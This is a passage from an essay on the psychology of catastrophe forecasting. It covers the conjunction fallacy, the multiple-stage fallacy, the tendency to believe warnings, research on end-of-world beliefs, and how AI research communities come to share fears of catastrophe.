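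Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers another account. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. While doing so, they look for different evidence, weigh it differently and neglect the alternatives. If Koehler is right, someone who spends years working out how civilisation will collapse may become more confident that it will, partly because the work requires assuming it.

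It seems fairly certain that an explanation raises confidence. The review found this effect across many studies, and Tešić and Hahn more recently described research as consistently showing it. The size of the effect is less certain. Carroll's two samples were small, one of his measures showed no effect, and a summary of published studies is weaker evidence than a large preregistered test.

### Listing the ways it could happen

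A forecaster can also make an event seem likelier by dividing it into kinds. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis and s(A) is the support for its alternative, then

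**judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))**

Suppose a reader assigns a support of 2 to "civilisation collapses this century" and 8 to "it does not collapse". The reader's judged probability of collapse is 2/10, or 20 percent. A writer then lists nuclear war, a pandemic, crop failure and a solar storm, and the support for collapse rises to 5. The judged probability becomes 5/13, or 38 percent, although the reader already knew of all four dangers. If someone else then lists how societies cope with each danger, and the support for survival rises to 15, the judged probability of collapse falls to 5/20, or 25 percent.

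Doctors respond to lists in much the same way. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford. Half of them divided the probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The rest saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69 percent in total, although these four options cover exactly what "none of the above" covered in the short list. They gave gastroenteritis an average of 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

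Some of that change may have been an improvement, because a doctor who had forgotten appendicitis was right to think again. Forgetting can't explain a second result. At Tel Aviv University, 52 doctors each judged one of four possible outcomes for a man with a heart attack. Their averages were 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for dying later within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, yet the averages add up to 164 percent. When medical students judged only whether he would survive his stay in hospital or die there, the averages added up to 99 percent. (Simple yes-or-no judgments don't always add up so neatly. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100 percent.)

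### Six steps at 80 percent

Suppose that Ines persuades Tomas to write down what would follow a strong solar storm. His story has six steps. The storm burns out many large transformers, the utilities run out of spares, and factories without power can't build new ones. Water and fuel then stop flowing, governments lose control, and no region recovers well enough to help the others. Tomas gives each step 80 percent, and he would happily bet on any one of them. If the steps are independent, the probability that all six happen is

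**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26**

After four steps, the story's probability has already fallen to 41 percent. People usually miss this. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, cites evidence that people overestimate the 48 percent chance that seven events will all happen when each has a probability of 90 percent. They also underestimate the 52 percent chance that at least one of seven events will happen when each has a probability of 10 percent.

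Ten years later, Yudkowsky warned that people could abuse this kind of multiplication to make almost anything look improbable, and he called the abuse the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at about 75 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the argument, grants that a low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people, so the 25 percent is better evidence of a mistake than the original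 2 percent.

Ines could lower Tomas's 26 percent without learning anything new about power grids. She could split "the utilities run out of spares" into three steps: they own few, their neighbours won't lend any, and nobody can move the ones they find. The chain would then have eight steps, and if each were given 80 percent, its probability would be 17 percent. The three new steps would need about 93 percent each to keep their combined probability at the original 80 percent, and many people hesitate to name figures that high. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who keeps to moderate numbers can push a probability towards zero by adding stages.

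The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that modern society is fragile, in which case each step has a 95 percent chance, and a 25 percent chance that it is robust, in which case each has 35 percent. Taken alone, a step still has a probability of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. But the probability of all six is now

**0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55**

This is more than double the earlier figure, because every step that happens is evidence that society is fragile. The second step has an 88 percent chance once the first has happened, and the chance rises to 95 percent by the sixth. The correct method is to multiply these conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky adds that they are hard to estimate, because people change their minds less over a hypothetical surprise than over a real one.

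Dependence between steps can also lower a story's probability. Burnt-out transformers might frighten governments into rationing fuel early, which would make the later steps less likely. Six steps that each have an 80 percent probability can have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how the steps are related.

Finally, another route may lead to the same end. A storm might leave the transformers intact but destroy the satellites that ships, banks and farms rely on. If that route has a 20 percent chance of ending industrial civilisation, independently of the first, the chance that neither route does so is 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.59, and the total risk is 41 percent. People can also abuse this calculation by treating related routes as independent. Ten independent routes at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance of disaster, but if all ten depend on the same rare failure, the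 chance could be as low as 10 percent.

Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't reason in stages at all. He most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate the chance of success for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his estimates were conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of no other promising route. He conceded that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75 percent chance of failure. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of steps to predict how many people will buy something, and that this works much better than a single guess. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, who recalled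 that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Kaufman has the better argument. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the mistakes Yudkowsky describes come from choosing the wrong numbers to multiply. Without the method, Tomas would have had no reason to doubt his story. Still, neither offers enough cases to show how often people get the numbers right.

### Errors in both directions

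Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning of human extinction, but his 2006 chapter describes how bias can make people too fearful as well as too reassured, sometimes from the same cause.

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one study the chapter cites, participants thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Their mistakes followed what newspapers chose to report. In another study, business students were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home from Thailand, $13.90 for the flights both ways and $7.44 for the whole trip. They offered the most for the narrowest cover, much as adding an earthquake to a scenario made a flood seem likelier.

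Yudkowsky thinks that people nevertheless tend to underestimate the risk of extinction. Residents of flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and nobody remembers a human extinction. Extinction could also happen in many ways, some of them unforeseen, and people underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen. A list of possible causes makes what he calls an "unpoetic-sounding prophecy", so a storyteller will usually pick one and describe it fully, which may leave an audience too worried about that cause and not worried enough about the rest.

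Detail can make a reassurance too convincing in the same way. A long list of safeguards sounds much the same whether all of them must work or only one. Suppose an official says a technology is safe because it has five safeguards, each 95 percent reliable. If any single failure leads to disaster and the safeguards are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 77 percent. The official would be right to feel safe if one working safeguard were enough to prevent disaster, since all five would then have to fail together.

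The chapter's claim that the conjunction fallacy has survived every test meant to disprove it is too strong, given the later results on incentives and on James. The chapter also cites no measurement of how the opposing errors balance out, so it gives readers reasons to check an estimate of extinction risk but no basis for deciding whether to raise or lower it.

### Reading a scenario

A detail lowers the probability of a scenario when it is one more thing that has to happen, but it can raise the probability when it is something the writer has found out. If a forecaster in Istanbul had learned that Soviet tanks had entered Poland, they should have sharply raised their estimate of a diplomatic break, but imagining the tanks was no reason to do so. Writers often mix findings and guesses in the same confident sentences. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who guesses at an unknown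 motive. The guess makes the case more coherent and may persuade a jury, but it can only make the case less likely to be true.

A reader can test whether a detail supports a forecast by crossing it out and seeing whether the probability of any step changes. If Ines writes that her region owns four spare transformers and that a new one takes eighteen months to build, a reader can check both facts, and without them would have less reason to believe that the spares will run out. But crossing out the evening and the match would not weaken Tomas's argument if he writes that the lights go out on a January evening during a football match.

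A scenario can be useful even when it is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible. If a scenario reveals a cause that readers had overlooked, they should raise their estimate of the event itself to at least the probability they give the scenario. Precise forecasts are also more informative, though less likely to be right, as when a forecaster predicts inflation of 6 to 9 percent rather than 3 to 12 percent. A dated scenario such as AI 2027, which narrates the arrival of superhuman AI step by step, therefore gives readers more to check than a vague warning.

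A carefully detailed account usually includes the points where events could go another way. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail, instead of setting one specific diagnosis against an unspecified "something else". A reader of Tomas's story could ask an engineer to describe just as fully how the grid would survive the storm. This is a version of what psychologists call considering the opposite. If the engineer's account names equipment and repair times while Tomas's names only what people would see and feel, hers gives the reader more reason to change a credence, even though his is more vivid.

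## Why warnings of disaster spread, and what the story gives its believers

Tomas's story about the solar storm has to pass from person to person before many people can believe it. Being a warning may help it spread, since experiments suggest that people believe warnings a little more readily than good news and think their sources know more.

### Believing the hazard more than the benefit

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compared warnings with good news by wording each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. For instance, a claim that 5 percent of people who try some activity get hurt would become a claim that 95 percent enjoy it unharmed. Because both versions state the same fact, a reader's background knowledge should not favour either.

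The researchers told 202 unpaid American volunteers that the statements came from the news. Each volunteer saw one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. Statements about hazards averaged 4.74 and statements about benefits 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. Psychologists usually call effects of the reported sizes medium (0.55 and 0.58 on Cohen's d, a scale based on standard deviations). Leaving out any single statement didn't remove the gap. The psychologist Hilbig had already found a similar gap among Germans with different statements, and Fessler and colleagues didn't know of his work when they ran theirs.

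They call this tendency negatively biased credulity, and they explain it by the costs of being wrong. Someone who ignores a true warning suffers the harm, while someone who heeds a false one only wastes a precaution. Suppose a villager hears that the nearest stream is poisoned. Walking to another stream costs an hour, and drinking poisoned water would cost 500 hours of illness. If the precaution costs C and the harm costs H, the walk is worthwhile whenever the villager's credence p is high enough that

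**p > C/H**

The threshold here is 1/500, or 0.2 percent, so a villager who thinks the warning has a 1 percent chance of being true should walk. If one in a hundred such warnings is true, the villager who heeds all hundred will walk 100 hours, 99 of them unnecessarily, and avoid 500 hours of illness. Engineers design smoke detectors on the same principle, which is why burnt toast sets them off. Claims about benefits have no such consistent imbalance, since missing a real patch of berries may be better or worse than searching for an imaginary one.

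This argument supports taking the precaution, but it doesn't by itself support believing the warning. The villager can walk to the other stream and still think the warning has only a 1 percent chance of being true. Fessler and colleagues think that natural selection built the caution into belief itself, and their volunteers did rate the hazards as more likely to be true. But the ratings can't show how the bias arose, and part of it may be sensible. The researchers point out that someone who mentions the 5 percent is normally giving a warning, and a listener may assume that the speaker has a reason for it.

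The case for heeding a doubtful warning also weakens as the precaution becomes more burdensome. If the villager had to abandon the village and lose 400 hours, the threshold would rise to 80 percent. Warnings about the end of the world are hard to judge this way because both the harm and some of the sacrifices proposed to prevent it are enormous.

The experiment with 977 people also measured how dangerous they thought the world was. Those who thought it more dangerous believed the statements about hazards slightly more, but not the statements about benefits. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived danger went with an increase of only 0.08 in belief. Fessler and colleagues suggest that such people may pass on more than their share of warnings (they may also be more likely to choose careers studying the dangers). But the experiment didn't measure what anyone passed on, and people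 may instead see the world as dangerous because they believe warnings easily.

### Why a warning makes its source look competent

A warning can also improve the reputation of the person who gives it. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) asked Americans to read two descriptions of the same product or activity, supposedly by different employees, and choose the more competent author. The descriptions differed in only one important sentence. In a pair about trekking in the Amazon, one author mentioned leeches that could leave serious burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Among the 111 people who took long enough to have read the texts, 73 percent chose the author who mentioned the leeches and 22 percent chose the other. For a recipe, where the only threat was that the meat would turn bitter if it simmered too long, 56 percent chose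 the author who gave the warning and 41 percent chose the other.

Boyer and Parren next tested whether readers were simply impressed by a critical tone. In an experiment with 129 people, the author who didn't mention leeches instead made a gloomy but harmless remark about the region's poverty. The author who mentioned leeches was still chosen by 71 percent. The researchers then tried warnings about new products. Sixty-seven percent chose the author who warned that a washing machine's fast spin could damage delicate fabrics, but warnings about a seaside resort and a brand of nappies made no reliable difference. They had predicted the last two results, because earlier readers had seen little difference in danger between the two versions of those texts. The advantage was fairly specific to competence. In a final experiment, 68 people again judged the author who gave the warning more competent,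 but also less pleasant and not consistently more honest.

The effect seems to depend on comparison. When 69 people read the descriptions one at a time and rated how useful each was, the first one they read scored 5.4 out of 7 if it contained a threat and 5.5 if it didn't. The warning gained an advantage only once people had read both. If this also holds for larger dangers, someone predicting disaster would gain most from appearing next to a calmer expert on the same subject, as in a television debate.

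Evidence about leeches and washing machines doesn't show whether the effect carries over to serious threats. Boyer and Parren conjecture that it is at least as strong for those, provided that people believe the rumour. They also suggest that people seldom test warnings, so the source of a false one may keep the reputation it earned. For example, a villager who is warned about the nearest stream and always avoids it never finds out that the water was safe.

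### From believing a warning to passing it on

Neither set of experiments measured whether people repeat warnings more often than good news. To look for the effect of many retellings, Fessler and colleagues collected 220 popular urban legends from the internet and asked seven students, who didn't know the hypothesis, whether each one described a hazard, a benefit or both. The students said a legend described a hazard 78 percent of the time and a benefit 24 percent of the time. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62 and 42 percent.

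If people believe claims about hazards more readily, hazards should be more common in the stories that survive. But people also notice and remember bad events better than good ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two influences. People can also enjoy and retell a story of doom without believing it.

These biases also can't fully explain why some warnings spread much further than others. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. His post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026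 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. All three warnings came from insiders, so a general readiness to believe in hazards can't explain why Coxon's drew about 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's.

Lichtenberg offers several explanations for the reach of Coxon's post. Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Most Americans also came to oppose new data centres during 2026, so the audience was already suspicious of the industry. This last explanation is plausible but hard to test with three posts. Sharma wrote nearly two years after Leike, just as opinion was turning, but reached the smallest audience of the three.

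The remaining explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one. Cascades can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Lichtenberg concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's. In Bayesian terms, if true and false warnings are about equally likely to go viral, going viral has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The colleagues had some inside knowledge, so their statements are better evidence, although people at one company may share the same mistakes.

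View counts are an even poorer measure of how many people were persuaded. One person can produce several views, and a reader who laughs at a post adds as much to the total as one who is worried by it. Lichtenberg's article treats 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts" that supposedly agree. To find out whether Coxon changed minds, a pollster would have had to ask the same people for their credence before and after they read the post.

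### What believers might gain

Tomas may also hold on to his story because it relieves him of uncertainty, since he believes he knows how things will end even if he doesn't know when. Psychologists call the wish for a definite answer the need for cognitive closure. The nearest evidence concerns conspiracy theories. Leman and Cinnirella (2013), in *Beliefs in conspiracy theories and the need for cognitive closure*, found no relationship between that need and conspiracy belief in a preliminary study, but it had only 30 participants, too few to detect anything but a fairly strong link. The idea that the need for closure helps sustain belief in catastrophe is still a conjecture.

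A believer may also value the sense of living at the decisive moment in history. Kaslon, in *An existential function of doomsday*, tested whether an approaching end makes life feel more meaningful. The 202 participants read an article with evidence that the end was near, either for the world or for bookstores. Kaslon expected the article about the world to increase the sense of meaning among people who were cynical or felt that their lives lacked meaning, but the results didn't support this. The test was limited, because reading one article is very different from holding a belief for years, but it gives no reason to think that believing in doom makes life feel more meaningful.

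Good (2026), in *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism (Imminent & Prepping Beliefs)*, looked for a cause of apocalyptic belief in how people think rather than in what the belief gives them. Good prompted participants to think either abstractly or concretely, and to focus either on achieving gains or on avoiding harm. Neither prompt had a statistically significant effect on how strongly they expected an imminent end or felt a need to prepare for one.

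There is slightly better evidence that having a personal role in the story helps believers. The psychologist Matthew Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who believe their actions matter in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. He regards this as a way of coping with an uncertain world. His evidence is a survey in which people with such beliefs also reported tolerating risk better, but people who are already calm about risk may find it easier to imagine themselves playing a part.

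### Terror management theory

A more ambitious account is terror management theory, according to which knowing they will die distresses people, and they relieve the distress by investing in a culture or religion that gives life a purpose beyond survival. An apocalyptic narrative could relieve this distress well, since it often promises the faithful a place in the world to come. In a typical experiment, psychologists ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something unpleasant, then compare how strongly the two groups defend their values.

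The writing task does bring death to mind, as the theory requires. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran the task in 22 laboratories in 11 countries with about 3,400 people, who wrote about either death or dental pain. Some then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. The effect was stronger immediately after writing than after a delay, although most supporters of the theory expect the reverse.

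The theory also depends on people responding to thoughts of death by defending their worldview, and attempts to replicate that response have gone badly. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tested more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories and failed to reproduce a well-known result, whether or not the original researchers helped. The estimated effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed attempts, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, to show that thinking about death makes people more patriotic.

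Several hundred published studies report that the theory works, but journals are more likely to publish successes. Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, a blog post highly critical of the field, reanalyses a 2025 summary of this literature. Only 2 percent of the effects in the summary went against the theory's predictions. If the true effects were small and journals published everything, chance alone should produce far more. After the post corrected what it identified as a coding error, its estimates of the average effect were between 0.05 and 0.17 standard deviations, so there may still be a small real effect in some settings.

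In one experiment that applied the theory to prophecy, thinking about death strengthened apocalyptic beliefs among people high in religious fundamentalism and weakened them among people low in it. The experiment used the kind of death reminder that failed in the larger replications, so it needs to be replicated too. The researcher Lifshin told PsyPost about five studies in which people who believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. However, someone can feel at peace with the idea of a disaster and still think it very unlikely.

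Overall, these experiments give little support to the idea that people believe in catastrophe because they need to. Tomas might be an exception, but a psychologist would have to show that he is.

### Five questions about the end of the world

Most of this research treats belief in the end as one thing that people have more or less of. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, divided it into parts. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States to develop a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale. Its 25 items measure five things:

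- how soon the person expects the end
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much control the person feels they have over it
- whether the end will ultimately be good or bad, which psychologists call its valence

In mid-2025 the team gave the scale to 1,409 Americans in a preregistered survey, recruiting Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

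That figure depends partly on the mix of religions in the sample. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports similar figures from national polls, 29 to 39 percent, but for the different question of whether people are living in the end times now. Billet told DW that some people take "end of the world" to mean human extinction or the destruction of the planet, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. The 28.9 percent therefore includes people who expect a transformation as well as people who expect a catastrophe.

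*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to expect the end of the world to have a divine cause and to be good. Nonreligious people rarely expected either and thought the end was further away, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause it. Younger people generally held stronger beliefs than older people, although evangelicals' beliefs were about as strong at every age, and older Muslims seemed to hold stronger beliefs than younger ones. Political orientation and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6 percent of the variation in beliefs, and gender and ethnicity each explained less than 2 percent.

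Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They said how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10 percent of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

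| Belief about the end | What went with it |
|---|---|
| It is close | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| God or a supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More support for extreme action |
| It will ultimately be good | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |

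We therefore can't reliably predict what someone will want to do about the end of the world just from knowing that they expect it soon. Suppose two of Tomas's neighbours expect the world to end within twenty years. One thinks a nuclear war will end it but that protest could still prevent the war, and the other is waiting for God to keep a promise. The survey suggests that the first will be more willing to pay for prevention. Petrova notes that past movements differed just as much, with some believers starting revolutions and others waiting passively.

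In the survey, believers in an early end supported more action than others did, and UC Irvine quotes Billet as saying that they "care deeply". This also counts against the view that such believers stop caring about the future. It fits the error-cost argument, since people who think a harm is large and near have more reason to accept a burdensome precaution.

The researchers were puzzled that people who think the end will be good supported extreme action. They checked religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but neither explained it. Part of the answer may be that the list of actions included overthrowing the government. Someone who hopes for a better world after this one might support that for its own sake, and not to prevent a disaster. If so, the link between expecting a good end and supporting action should be strong for the question about overthrow and weak for the question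 about spending.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't separate cause from effect. Expecting the end may make people see risks as more severe, or frightening news about risks may convince them that the end is near. A third trait could also produce both, although the links remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and several other traits. StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end accounted for roughly 15 percent of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and 16 percent of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate.

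All the participants lived in North America, and the religious ones belonged to Abrahamic faiths, so the pattern may differ among people who think of time as a cycle. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the researchers didn't test how beliefs about the end relate to responses to risk in Canada. They also asked people what they would support but didn't observe how they acted, and it is much easier to endorse spending a tenth of the national income in a questionnaire than to vote for the taxes.

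## How technical communities come to share the belief

Most of the Americans in the End of World survey had no special knowledge of the dangers they expected. By contrast, many of the people who fear AI build it. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, but many of its builders and heaviest users worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. The builders may worry because they know more. They may also be influenced by who joins technical communities and how membership changes them, and these influences can make a community complacent as well as fearful.

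### Who joins and who stays

A community can come to share a belief even if none of its members changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 engineers could join a new field, and 100 of them already think the technology might cause a catastrophe. If 40 percent of the worried engineers join and 5 percent of the others do, the field gains 40 worried members and 45 unworried ones. The worried make up 10 percent of the candidates but 47 percent of the field. If a tenth of the worried members and a fifth of the unworried ones then leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the worried will make up 62 percent of the field after five years.

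Anthropic began with strong selection of this kind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Since hiring explained much of the agreement, a newcomer who noticed that most colleagues feared a catastrophe would have learned relatively little about the risk itself.

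Newcomers then learn from the people around them. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. The article credits these with establishing a "constellation of beliefs".

Funders can also spread beliefs through a technical community. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy set up a team to investigate the key beliefs behind its priorities, especially those about AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Carlsmith joined the team in 2019, later led it, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025. People who move from a funder to an organization that does the work bring good research with them,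 along with any mistakes it contains.

A person's standing can influence others as much as their arguments do. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls being recruited in 2022, when he was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder told him in a casual chat that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment. He was writing from memory about one junior job, so his account shows only that standing can have this effect.

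Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and according to Nolan its market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading, though it has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee with shares gains if investors think AI is powerful, and loses if governments or customers decide that it is too dangerous to use. Vendrov's recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. Such a pledge reduces an employee's personal gain, but it makes funding for the causes they care about depend on the share price.

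Giving up a belief has different consequences from leaving a company. Jacob Coxon left his job at Anthropic but kept the belief, and found a large audience for it. Someone who stops believing may keep the job but lose the sense that it matters, and may disappoint friends who still believe. Confidentiality agreements, which Vendrov also signed, make it harder for people who leave to explain what changed their minds. If doubters leave quietly, as they may after a failed prediction, the people who remain hear less disagreement.

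The shared belief may still be right: people who worry about cancer are probably more likely to become oncologists, and cancer is still dangerous.

A shared expectation can also change events. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the sociologists' example of a bank run, in which customers expect a bank to fail and cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Anthropic's founders feared careless AI development and responded by building AI, which gave other developers another competitor to keep up with. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows now consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

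### Ten colleagues and one argument

A newcomer who gives catastrophe a credence of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose the newcomer learns that ten respected colleagues believe a catastrophe is coming, and thinks each of them is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Each opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the colleagues reached their views independently, from different evidence, the newcomer should multiply all ten ratios:

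**1/99 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/99**

These odds are about 10 to 1, a credence of 0.91.

Now suppose that all ten believe it because of the same essay. Once the newcomer knows that the essay persuaded one colleague, learning that it persuaded nine more adds almost nothing, because a persuasive essay would have won them over whether or not its conclusion was true. The ten opinions should therefore count as one piece of evidence, which raises the odds to 2/99, a credence of 0.02. A newcomer who still doubles the odds for each colleague ends up with odds about a thousand times higher than at the start, instead of twice as high.

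Most real cases fall in between. If each of the other nine colleagues had also searched the essay for mistakes, their agreement would add a little evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for each, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.1⁹, or about 4.7, and the newcomer's credence rises to between 4 and 5 percent.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. If ten engineers say that AI is safe because people can always switch a machine off, they have given one argument, which should halve the odds of catastrophe at most. A listener who treats their statements as ten independent pieces of evidence, each halving the odds, will divide the odds by 1,024.

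Companies have used their employees' opinions as evidence of safety. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of it automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgment rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Sixteen people who use a model for different tasks know more about it than one person does, but they work for the same company and probably discuss the model with one another, so their answers are weaker evidence than sixteen independent opinions.

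A newcomer can find out how much independent evidence there is by asking colleagues why they hold the belief instead of how confident they are. Agreement among ten people deserves less weight if they all recommend the same essay than if each gives a different reason.

### Jaron Lanier's six beliefs

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that his own colleagues had stopped asking for reasons. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, described a set of interlocking beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism":

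1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will improve the quality of information systems as well as their size and speed.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will overwhelm people and everything else, perhaps around 2020.

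Lanier called the sixth belief an "eschatological cataclysm", after eschatology, the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. He wrote that many of his friends and colleagues believed some version of it.

The fourth and fifth beliefs support the sixth in a fairly specific way. Before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and Lanier saw no sign that people could do it. Believers therefore expected software to evolve on its own. Evolution would supply the creativity, and Moore's law would supply the speed. (Moore's law is the observation that the computing power available for a given price doubles roughly every year and a half.)

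A belief held as part of a package like this is hard to drop alone. Suppose a believer gives each of the first five beliefs a credence of 0.95 and thinks that together they imply the sixth. The doubts about the five add up to 0.25, so the probability that all five are true is at least 0.75, however they are related, and the sixth must be at least as probable. To lower the sixth to 0.1, the believer would have to raise the total doubt about the five to at least 0.9, for instance by lowering each credence to 0.82. The believer would therefore have to rethink what people are and how creativity works, as well as whether computers will take over.

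The believer may also have to disagree with friends. Lanier refused to count computers among the things that deserve empathy, and reported that this position was "unpopular and even resented" in his professional and social circles. He wrote that most of his colleagues now assumed that computers could be conscious.

The beliefs Lanier described depended less on one another than he suggested, though. Computers could overwhelm people whether or not subjective experience exists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's main targets, agreed with him that subjective experience exists and still expected machines to surpass people. Lanier asked readers to judge his objection to the sixth belief separately from the rest. Open Philanthropy's four hypotheses are easier to separate, since someone can accept "soon" and "big" while rejecting "bad".

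### Kurzweil's reply

Lanier objected to the sixth belief by arguing that software doesn't improve as hardware does. A program that indexed the files on his laptop, for example, had taken about an hour ten years earlier but had to run overnight on a far faster machine. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections, and many programs need more than twice the time for a problem twice as large. He wrote that software is also brittle, because one small error can stop a whole program, and large systems contain old code that nobody can safely change.

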